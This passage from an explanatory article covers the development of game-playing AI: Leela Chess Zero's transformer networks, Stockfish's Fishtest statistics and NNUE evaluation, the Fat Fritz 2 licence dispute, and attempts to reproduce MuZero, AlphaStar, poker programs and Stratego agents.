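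Monroe and Chalmers also compared a six-million-parameter transformer with AlphaZero's own network, again without search. The transformer used a different encoding, with learned vectors for each pair of squares. Playing its top-ranked move, it was rated 2,105, compared with 1,620 for AlphaZero's network, and used an eighth of the computation. The two networks did not play each other. AlphaZero's rating comes from DeepMind's paper, while Monroe and Chalmers rated theirs through 1,000 games against DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model. Their network also had the advantage of learning from games played by a much newer version of Leela.

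One of Monroe and Chalmers' examples shows that their transformer can judge a position better than an engine that searches far more positions. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself. The paper's largest network, without search, gave a 76% probability of a draw and 93% probability to the only move that kept the draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose the position to illustrate a strength, so it can't show how often such cases occur.

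The same architecture can also learn to predict human moves. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, it matched the player's choice 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system, which was more than four times larger and used search. Other researchers have studied how Leela's transformers work internally, for example in Jenner, Kapur and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

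### Choosing which ideas to keep

Leela's contributors tested dozens of changes to the transformer. Because a slower network leaves time for fewer visits, the project described gains by how much larger a network would have to be to play as well, and set them against the loss of speed:

| Change | Equivalent increase in size | Cost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bias for each pair of squares | 50% | negligible | yes |
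| Biases generated from the position | a further 50% | 10% lower throughput | yes |
| Whole board added to each square's input | 15% | 5% more delay | yes |
| Mixture of experts | none noticeable | | no |
| Gated linear units | none noticeable | | no |

The two rejected techniques had worked well in other fields. Both change the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. A mixture of experts activates only part of such a layer for each token, and a gated linear unit multiplies two of the layer's intermediate results. The developers had already found that making these layers much wider hardly helped. They suspect that chess transformers rely mainly on attention, so improving the feed-forward layers would help little.

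Splitting attention into many small heads improved play, down to heads of eight numbers each, but such small heads slowed training so much that BT3 and BT4 use heads of 32 numbers instead.

A more ambitious attempt failed in 2025–26, when the team tried putting BT4, which had learned from stored games, back into the self-play loop. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) reposts the developers' account from April. They had tried several approaches, including resetting and retraining parts of the network, but each time the network only returned to its previous strength. Better networks evidently don't automatically restart AlphaZero's cycle of improvement.

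Contributors can also now test alternative search algorithms more easily, because Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* allows several to exist side by side in the program. One of them replaces the search tree with a graph, as KataGo did in 2022. As of April 2026, the team had not decided whether to make the graph search the default.

### Leela in 2026

The transformers brought Leela titles but did not restore it to first place. Versions with these networks beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11 and won two other TCEC events, Swiss 6 and Swiss 7. In the longer superfinals, Leela lost to Stockfish six seasons in a row. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum thread, gives its scores out of 100:

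| Season | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's score | 41.5 | 48 | 48 | 43 | 41.5 | 42.5 |

Leela nearly caught up with Stockfish in Seasons 24 and 25, then fell back as Stockfish also improved. That improvement came partly from Leela, because Stockfish's developers trained Stockfish 19 on positions they had rescored with a Leela network.

When Leela and Stockfish play without prepared openings, it is now almost impossible to tell which is stronger. In a 100-game blitz match in September 2025, they drew 99 games, and Leela won the other when Stockfish ran out of time, according to *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025). Engine testers therefore often start games from unbalanced openings and have each engine play both colours.

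Leela missed the superfinal of Season 29 in 2026. It scored 31 points in the top division, behind Stockfish (35) and Reckless (34), a newer conventional engine, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41. In Chess.com's separate championship that winter, Leela was last of six engines after 52 games of the semifinal.

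The latest release of Leela Chess Zero that can be confirmed is *lc0 v0.32.1*, from November 2025, which mostly fixes bugs. In April 2026 the developers hoped to publish another soon. They credited one contributor with doing much of the engine's development almost alone. Training had been interrupted repeatedly since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move. The team had copied about 30% of the server's data to a replacement before the transfer stopped, and did not know whether it could recover the rest.

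## Stockfish: how an older engine absorbed the new methods

Stockfish is nine years older than AlphaZero and is not a re-implementation of it. Marco Costalba started the project in 2008 from Glaurung, an open-source chess engine by Tord Romstad. After Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, its developers kept their conventional search and looked for a better way to evaluate positions. In 2020 they adopted a small neural network from computer shogi, and a year later they began training it on Leela Chess Zero's data.

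### A fast search with a cheap evaluation

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose the engine is choosing a move for White and has found that move A gives White a half-pawn advantage. It then examines move B, and the first reply it considers for Black leaves White slightly worse. White will not choose B whatever Black's other replies are, so the engine can skip them.

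The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of six moves. An alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first needs to evaluate only

30³ + 30³ − 1 = 53,999

of the final positions. Real engines can't order moves perfectly, but they come close enough to search far deeper than an exhaustive search could.

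In DeepMind's 2017 preprint, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. AlphaZero compensated by evaluating each position much more accurately. Its search also averages many evaluations, while Stockfish's alpha-beta search passes the value of a single final position up the tree, so one serious error can decide the move. Stockfish reduces that risk by searching deeper, which requires very fast evaluation. Until 2020, that meant using hand-written rules about material, pawn structure, king safety and similar features.

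These rules were still improving. According to its developers, Stockfish 11, the last release without a neural network, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's score in that 1,000-game match corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo. Conventional methods may therefore have caught up with AlphaZero, but the 150-point gain was measured in games between versions of Stockfish, and nobody outside DeepMind could arrange a rematch.

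### Fishtest

Most of that improvement came through Fishtest, Gary Linscott's volunteer testing system. A developer submits a changed version of Stockfish. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that the volunteers' computers download the source code of the old and new versions, compile both, play them against each other and upload the results. The volunteers thus help decide which changes to keep, while Leela's produce training data.

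In mcostalba's early forum thread on Fishtest, *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, the developer of the rival engine Houdini called mass testing "a necessary evil" and argued that the real challenge was having good ideas. Another participant replied that Stockfish's testing also helped by showing people which ideas had worked and which had not. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in Fishtest's first 12 months, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. By June 2026, Fishtest had used over 20,200 years of processor time to play more than 10 billion games, or roughly a minute per game.

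Fishtest needs so many games because most improvements are tiny. A gain of one Elo raises the expected score per game from 0.5 to 0.50144. After 10,000 games, chance typically moves the average score by about 0.0022, more than the 0.00144 gained.

A fixed number of games would also waste effort on changes that are clearly good or bad. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds two points. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the second hypothesis fits the results than the first. The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. These limits come from an error rate of 5% on each side, since ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94.

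### One test in numbers

In August 2026 the developers tested a network they had trained with a different optimizer. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports 36,650 wins, 36,248 losses and 66,344 draws in one of the matches, played at a long time limit. The new version's average score was 0.501444, a gain of about one Elo.

Fishtest plays each opening twice with colours reversed and scores the two games as a pair. If an opening strongly favours White, each version usually wins once and the pair counts as even, which removes much of the luck. In the August match, the standard deviation per game was 0.220 calculated from pairs and 0.362 calculated from single games. The number of games needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so pairing cut that number by a factor of about 2.7.

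Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system sets its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which takes this spread into account. Normalized Elo is the margin above an even score, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by 347.4. Here that gives

0.001444 / 0.2202 × 347.4 ≈ 2.28

For N games, hypotheses x₀ and x₁, and a measured gain x, the ratio is approximately

LLR ≈ N × (x₁ − x₀) × (x − (x₀ + x₁)/2) / 347.4²

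The hypotheses in this match were 0 and 2, so the ratio was

139,242 × 2 × (2.28 − 1) / 347.4² ≈ 2.95

which is just enough to pass and matches the value that Fishtest reported. The same approximation predicts how long a test with these settings should run on average, depending on what the change is really worth:

| True gain in ordinary Elo | Expected games | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 5% |
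| 0.5 | 258,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 133,000 | 98% |
| 2 | 50,000 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 17,000 | almost 100% |

Tests run longest when the true value lies about halfway between the hypotheses. In the forum thread *SPRT questions* (Blass), a chess programmer posted a Fishtest result that was still undecided after 233,707 games.

A change normally has to pass one test with ten seconds per player and another with 60, plus a small increment for each move. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing each test, only about one in 400 will pass both. Changes that simplify the code face an easier test, which requires only that the engine not become noticeably weaker. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns that passing doesn't guarantee acceptance, because maintainers may reject a small gain that makes the program much more complicated.

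The August network evaluated positions more accurately than the previous one but ran more slowly, so its results depended on the time limit. With little time, it failed even the easier test after 376,800 games. When Fishtest measured time by positions searched instead of seconds, the network passed after 22,812 games. Only longer games gave the better evaluation enough time to make up for the lost speed, and the developers accepted the network after it passed two tests at long time limits.

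Fishtest also tunes numerical constants. It plays a pair of games between a version with the constant slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, then moves the constant a little towards the winner's value. Over many thousands of games, the random movements largely cancel out and the useful ones add up. Fishtest also runs a statistical check for computers whose results differ too much from everyone else's, to guard against faulty or dishonest volunteers.

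### A neural network that updates itself in small steps

Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, introduced the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, for shogi in 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, shogi engines derived from Stockfish, such as YaneuraOu, adopted it. The method then spread to chess, where a programmer known as nodchip provided the first tools for training such networks for Stockfish.

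A network on AlphaZero's scale would have made Stockfish's search hopelessly slow. NNUE avoids most of the work by using the fact that consecutive positions in a search are almost identical. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes the first version's input. It has two halves, one for each king, and each half has

64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024

yes-or-no inputs. Apart from a remnant of the shogi version, each input stands for one combination of the king's square, another piece's type and colour, and that piece's square. At most 30 inputs per half are on at any time, because a chess game never has more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

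The first layer turns each half into 256 numbers, called an accumulator. Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the accumulator is the sum of the lists for the inputs that are on, plus a constant. After a move, the engine updates it as follows:

1. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts the weights for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3. For both halves together, that takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions.
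2. If the move captures a piece, the engine also subtracts the captured piece's weights.
3. If a king moves, every input in that king's half changes, so the engine recalculates that half from the beginning. The other half changes only if the king captures something.
4. When the search takes a move back, the engine returns to the accumulator it saved before the move.

Calculating both halves from scratch with all 30 pieces would take 15,360 additions, 15 times as many as the knight move requires. The weights are whole numbers, so repeated adding and subtracting causes no rounding errors.

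The remaining layers can't use this shortcut, because a change to the accumulator can affect all of their inputs, so they have to be small. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives their sizes as 512 inputs to 32 outputs, 32 to 32, and 32 to one. Together they need 17,440 multiplications, and a modern processor can do many of these at once with vector instructions. Leela's BT4 network, by comparison, needs 7.6 billion operations per position. Stockfish's networks have grown since 2020 but are still far smaller than Leela's.

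### From hand-written rules to a network

Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the main code on August 6, 2020. Their *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* says they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict the result of a search. But those searches relied on Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, so the first networks learned indirectly from human chess knowledge.

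The network was slower than the old evaluation rules. On the day it arrived, a contributor proposed using it only when material was roughly balanced, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020). When one side is a queen ahead, a crude evaluation is usually good enough, and the engine can use the time saved to search deeper. Combining the two methods added about 20 Elo.

Stockfish 12 followed in September. Doggers (2020), in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported the gain over Stockfish 11 and the developers' claim that the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. Some of the 130 points came from other improvements in the release, but estimates from August had put NNUE's contribution at around 100.

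The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three more years and removed it from the code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation reposted in Lichess' *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it. Later versions still used some human knowledge. Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs for threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

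### Training on a rival's data

In February 2021 the Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero release announcements included the same sentence, which promised that the teams would "join forces to demonstrate our commitment to open source chess engines" and to open tools and open data. Two months later the Leela Chess Zero team admitted that this had led to nothing more formal. Meanwhile, one of its developers had trained an NNUE network called LcFiSh on Leela's data as an April Fools' joke.

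Leela's team provided billions of positions evaluated by its network, and Stockfish's developers combined them with billions of their own to train Stockfish 14, which came out in July. The new version won four times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 13. Stockfish 14 also had a larger and better-designed network, so the result doesn't show how much Leela's data contributed. Later releases relied on Leela more heavily. Stockfish 18's training used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data, and a strong Leela network evaluated hundreds of billions of positions for Stockfish 19.

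This transfer works because Leela's network, which is too slow for Stockfish to use during a search, is needed only once, during training. Stockfish's small network can learn to approximate Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish can then evaluate hundreds of times as many positions as Leela can search.

Some in computer chess questioned whether a Stockfish trained on Leela's data was still an independent engine. A dispute had already arisen in 2019 over the TCEC championship's rules against clones, involving two engines that shared some of Leela's code. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a forum thread from June 17, 2021, about whether TCEC would let the new Stockfish play. TCEC allowed it, and Stockfish beat Leela in that summer's superfinal.

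The case for admitting Stockfish as a separate engine is strong. It has its own search, code and network design, and training on Leela's evaluations copies none of Leela's weights. The two engines also still differ enough for one to beat the other. But their evaluations are no longer independent evidence. If Leela's network consistently misjudges a type of position, Stockfish's may learn the same mistake, so a player who checks one engine against the other can't treat their agreement as full confirmation. Stockfish's victories over Leela are also weaker evidence than they once were about whether conventional search is better than AlphaZero's approach, because part of Stockfish's strength now comes from AlphaZero-style self-play.

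### The dispute over Fat Fritz 2

Stockfish is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the program. Anyone who distributes a modified version must tell users about their rights and give them the source code under the same licence. In February 2021 ChessBase, a German chess software company, began selling Fat Fritz 2 for about €100. It was Stockfish with few changes to the code and a different, larger neural network.

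ChessBase could legally charge for Fat Fritz 2, but Stockfish's developers objected that it had hidden the program's origin and repeatedly failed to meet the licence's conditions. They made a similar complaint about Houdini 6, which they said was also derived from Stockfish. After the complaints, ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stopped selling Houdini 6, but the two sides could not agree on whether it could continue to distribute Stockfish. The developers declared ChessBase's licence permanently terminated, and in July 2021 they announced that they had sued the company in Germany.

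The parties settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed not to distribute products containing Stockfish for a year, after which it could resume if it followed the licence. It also agreed to appoint a compliance officer for free software and to publish information about the free software it used.

The settlement shows that volunteers can enforce the GPL against a company, though it took well over a year and a lawsuit. No court ruled on the central legal question of whether the developers could permanently end ChessBase's rights. The case also depended on ChessBase needing Stockfish's search code, which the GPL covers. Anyone who uploads a network to Fishtest releases it under CC0, which waives almost all rights, so a company that used only such a network would not have to share its improvements.

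### Better programs or faster computers?

Chess makes it easy to separate progress in software from progress in hardware, because old programs still run on new machines. When Stockfish's developers compare an old version with a new one, they run both on the same computer, so better hardware doesn't contribute to the difference. In 2021 they put Stockfish 14 at least 400 Elo ahead of Stockfish 7, a leading engine of 2016.

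Stockfish 17, released in September 2024, could analyse positions at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at about the same quality. Just over three years of changes to the program produced the same gain as hardware that doubled in speed roughly every 15 months.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated how strong a modern chess engine would have been on an old computer. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, from 2016, would have played at the same level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. In a follow-up, he put the engine's rating at about 3,400 on a computer from 2020 and about 3,000 on a typical PC from 1997, so 23 years of hardware progress added about 400 points. He concluded that better algorithms had been worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware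 progress.

These estimates are for Stockfish before NNUE. Hippke found that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones. NNUE was designed for ordinary processors, but it relies on vector instructions that a 486 lacked, so some of Stockfish's recent software progress would not carry over to old computers.

Improving the software also depended on hardware. A programmer in 1994 could have written some of Stockfish's later improvements but could not have played 139,242 games to find out whether one of them added even one Elo point. By 2023 Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish 16 release notes. Tests on equal machines correctly measure how much the program has improved, but they leave out the computing power its developers needed to improve it.

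### Stockfish in 2026

Stockfish 19, the latest release, came out on September 5, 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. They removed the smaller second network, used in some positions since version 16.1, because it had weakened play there. They also now train the main network with the same rounding that occurs when the engine converts its weights to small whole numbers.

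On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, about seven times as many as the version in DeepMind's preprint. Stockfish beat Reckless in TCEC's Season 29 to win its 19th title, and its 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish had faced Leela in ten of the previous 11 superfinals.

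## MuZero, AlphaStar and poker: systems that were harder to rebuild

Outsiders turned the AlphaZero papers into superhuman Go and chess programs within about two years, but they had less success with most of the game-playing systems that followed. They reproduced the method of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, mainly on small tasks. They rebuilt AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, for only part of the game. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, has no known public re-implementation. University researchers got far better results than DeepMind in the board game Stratego for less than $8,000, but they used their own method.

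### MuZero

DeepMind published MuZero in *Nature* in 2020. It plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, whereas MuZero learns a model that predicts what the search needs to know:

s₀ = h(o)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The function h turns the board or screen, o, into a list of numbers, s₀. Given such a list and a possible action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next list. The function f gives the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network, a policy p and a value v. The search can look many moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without running the game. In training, MuZero follows a few consecutive actions from a stored game and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the real rewards, the search's move probabilities and the later results. The lists of numbers don't have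 to describe the board, as long as the predictions are right.

DeepMind released pseudocode but no trained networks. It later released Mctx, a library containing the search procedures of AlphaZero and MuZero, but users have to supply their own network and training.

EfficientZero, an open program based on MuZero, learns each Atari game from 100,000 steps of four frames each, or about two hours of play at 60 frames a second. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that it averaged 194.3% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The median, which a few very high scores can't inflate, was 109.0%, so EfficientZero beat the human score in at least half the games. It nearly matched the performance of DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, with 1/500 of the data.

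MuZero's approach therefore works outside DeepMind. EfficientZero's result doesn't verify MuZero's own scores, which took far more training, or its strength in board games. *LightZero* (2023) makes smaller comparisons easier with a toolkit that puts nine algorithms derived from AlphaZero behind one interface. Developers of Go and chess engines had little reason to adopt a learned model, because ordinary code applies the rules of those games quickly and without error.

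### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Players choose one of three races, Zerg, Terran or Protoss, each with different units and buildings. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then improved through league training. StarCraft II strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version may keep returning to strategies it has abandoned. DeepMind's league therefore kept old versions as opponents and trained agents called exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

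Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent first tried to copy this league on a smaller scale, with one main agent and four exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days their strategies had too little variety. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) concluded in *TStarBot-X* that a faithful re-implementation of AlphaStar cannot succeed with limited computing power. They then trained six starting networks for the exploiters, each on human games with particular units or strategies, and added hand-written rules for a few critical situations.

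A second Tencent team later got further with a copy of AlphaStar's league, though the team trained the copy for only ten days, as a baseline for its own agent, ROA-Star. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that the copy's main agent won 70% of its games against all the agents from both leagues, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. It trains some of its exploiters to pursue particular strategies and learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight.

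The table compares AlphaStar with three systems that followed its method. DI-star comes from SenseTime, another Chinese company.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star | DI-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores | 288 GPUs, 12,600 CPU cores | 64 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores per agent | not stated |
| League training | 44 days | 33 days | 50 days | 5 weeks |
| Human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 120,938 | not stated |
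| Races | all three | Zerg | Protoss | Zerg |
| Results against people | above 99.8% of ranked players | 9–1 against two master-level players | 35–30 against four professionals | claims parity with professionals |

The later systems had an easier task than AlphaStar. The game's three races make six possible pairings, and AlphaStar learned all six, while each later system learned only one. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star also trained on a single map. Neither of the master-level players who lost to TStarBot-X specialised in Zerg.

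Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman, but its match results don't support that. In three 20-game series against professionals, it won 32 games and lost 28, a result that two equally strong players could easily produce. Its win rate was higher at first and fell as the professionals learned how it played. Huang and colleagues also claim that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but the figures they report for a single agent, 11,000 training steps a second against AlphaStar's 50,000, differ by less than a factor of five.

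Anyone can play against DI-star. The project's README, *DI-star* (OpenDILab, 2021), offers trained networks, the training code and a guide to training on one PC, and it rates the main network at master or grandmaster level. SenseTime (2022) announced that the program had played 100 million games in five weeks and matched top professionals. DI-star's strength is less certain than ROA-Star's because SenseTime gave no scores.

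DeepMind released part of AlphaStar. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) published the network design, the tools for preparing data and an agent that imitates human players. They also set a benchmark for programs that learn only from stored games. Agents must learn all three races and ten maps from 1.4 million games by the top 22% of players. Their best agents beat AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent 90% of the time. Researchers can work on the benchmark without running a league, but a high score is little evidence that they could reproduce the agent that reached grandmaster level.

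### The obstacles in StarCraft II and Dota 2

The rules of Go take only a few pages of code, but those of StarCraft II are far too complicated to rewrite, so every training game has to run in software owned by the company Blizzard. Blizzard also changes the game. OpenDILab's DI-star was trained on versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3, and a patch in March 2022 affected its play so much that OpenDILab tells users to install the older version 4.10.0.

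Human games were less of a problem because Blizzard has made about 20 million of them public, but they still needed careful selection. Han and colleagues' imitation agent beat one of the game's built-in opponents 68% of the time when it learned from the games without weighting them, and 90% when training gave some games more weight than others.

Testing was harder because Han and colleagues could not enter their agent on Battle.net for an official rank without Blizzard's permission, and Huang and colleagues had no access either. Both teams had to recruit individual players, which limited them to a few dozen games. By contrast, anyone who trains a Go network can test it against KataGo thousands of times, paying only for electricity.

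DeepMind published recordings of AlphaStar's Battle.net games, which allowed some scrutiny. In them, Huang and colleagues found grandmasters easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. *Revisiting of AlphaStar* also lists weak scouting among the agent's limitations. But outsiders couldn't try these strategies against the agent to measure how often they worked.

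OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and beat the world champions in 2019. According to Han and colleagues, it trained on 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores, almost 14 times as many cores as they had. OpenAI described the method in a paper but did not release the trained network. Cost is the most likely reason nobody has rebuilt the system. A lack of data cannot be the reason, because OpenAI Five did not use human games. Anyone rebuilding it would also have to recreate its hand-designed rewards and keep up with Valve's regular changes to the game.

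### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker has short rules and takes little compute to simulate, but AlphaZero's method cannot be applied to it directly because the players hide their cards. The value of a bet depends on what happens afterwards, like the value of a chess position, but also on which other hands the player would have bet with.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If a share b of such bets are bluffs, and the opponent beats only bluffs, the call breaks even when

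200 × b = 100 × (1 − b)

which gives b = 1/3. A player who bluffs more often loses money to opponents who always call, and one who bluffs less often gives them an easy fold. A program therefore can't evaluate a bluff without knowing how often it bluffs. The leading poker programs handle this by reasoning about all the hands a player might hold at once. In Texas hold'em there are only 1,326.

DeepStack, from a Canadian and Czech university team, was one of the first programs to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, in 2017. Its developers released code for Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, so outsiders who wanted the full game had to scale it up themselves. In 2020 Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues reported that their re-implementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, a strong poker program that anyone can play online, while their improved version, Supremus, beat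 Slumbot by a wide margin. The original DeepStack might not have lost, since a re-implementation can be weaker than the original, and nobody outside the team could test the original.

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, but its developers withheld the code. Others have made public attempts to follow its description, but none is known to have repeated its result against professionals. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits ReBeL, a later Facebook program, with combining DeepStack's learning and the search used by Libratus, another poker program. Facebook released ReBeL's code for the simpler game of liar's dice, so researchers could study the method but had to rebuild the poker player.

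Meta, formerly Facebook, was more open with Cicero, publishing its code in 2022 so researchers could examine how it chose moves and wrote messages. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private. Rebuilding it from the paper alone would have been difficult because Cicero learned to negotiate from human players' messages. Self-play can't easily replace that data, since two programs could develop a way of communicating that people don't understand. Every serious test also needs human opponents who are willing to negotiate.

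### Stratego after DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Pieces reveal their ranks only when they fight, so there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to consider each one, as the poker programs did. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play without search. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind announced that the game "has now been mastered".

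DeepNash had won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, a Stratego website. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out that most players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the top players it faced.

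Sokota and colleagues built their own program, Ataraxos. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, 4 for four days |
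| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |
| World championship demonstrations | 19–9 (2023) | 38–2 (2025) |

The DeepNash estimate relies on one developer's memory of how long training took, and the figure for Ataraxos covers only the final run. Newer chips account for some of the saving, but they don't explain why Ataraxos needed only about 1/30 as many games and 1/100 as many examples as DeepNash.

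Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies, because each change in one player's strategy changes the other's best reply. Sokota and colleagues reduce this cycling by penalising strategies that become too predictable or change too quickly. The penalty for predictability and the size of the network's updates both start large and shrink as the network improves.

Ataraxos also searches, which DeepNash did not. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. For each candidate move, the program simulates the next 40 moves from many such guesses and averages the network's evaluations of the resulting positions, giving a value q(a). It then makes one more update of the kind used in training. With the penalties set as they were for the match, the new probability of move a is proportional to

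exp( (q(a) + 0.02 ln p(a) + 0.002 ln m(a)) / 0.022 )

where p(a) is the move network's probability for the move and m(a) is its probability if the program simply picked a piece and then a move at random. If two moves have the same p and m, a lead of 0.01 in value gives the better move a probability of 61%, and a lead of 0.1 gives it 99%. The program thus stays unpredictable when the choice is close. The search added 123 Elo points to the network's rating. Without the p(a) term, the rating fell to 362 points below that of the network alone, because the search relied too much on the opponent playing like its own network.

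Ataraxos, whose code is public, is not a re-implementation of DeepNash. DeepMind had released code for DeepNash's learning algorithm, R-NaD, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, but not a complete program that others could run. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever it required, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two programs can therefore be compared only by their results against human opponents.

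The open chess and Go projects contributed to this result. Ataraxos scores its moves with a technique that Sokota and colleagues took from Monroe and Chalmers' paper on Leela Chess Zero. David Wu, KataGo's developer, co-authored the earlier work behind Ataraxos's search.

### What made a system rebuildable

Generals.io, an online strategy game, helps to show which features of StarCraft II made AlphaStar hard to rebuild. Its players also act in real time and see only part of the map, but its rules are simple enough to reimplement. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator that runs up to 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU. The simulator exactly reproduced all 10,000 ranked games used to check it. After a week of training on four GPUs, without human games or a league, the paper's program beat the two strongest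 human players 189–67 and 32–18.

By comparison, TStarBot-X used 12,600 CPU cores to supply its training GPUs with a total of about 4,500 game steps a second. That rate reflects the time the network took to choose moves, while the Generals.io rate is for random moves, but the gap is still very large. Hidden information and long games evidently don't prevent training with little compute if simulation is fast. Simulation speed isn't the only difference, however, because Generals.io offers at most 4,761 choices per turn, compared with roughly 10²⁶ in StarCraft II.

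Exact rules matter because they make a fast simulator possible and because they don't change. Go is the same game it was in 2018, so the results of a network from that year can still be compared with those of new networks. By contrast, DI-star can play at full strength only in an old version of StarCraft II.

Volunteers could share the work of training Leela Zero because its self-play games were still useful if they arrived late. Straka and colleagues' method, like many that train without a search, learns from games played by the current network, and old games quickly lose their value. If a home computer took an hour to return a game, it would often be too late to use. League training is harder still because the organisers must also keep several agents learning at once and decide which ones should play each other.

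A clear measure of strength lets developers notice a bad change before they train on it for months. Generals.io has a public ranking that accepts programs. Straka and colleagues' agent, running on a laptop, played 1,147 rated games there in two months, and anyone can look them up. StarCraft II has a comparable ranking, but outside researchers could not use it.

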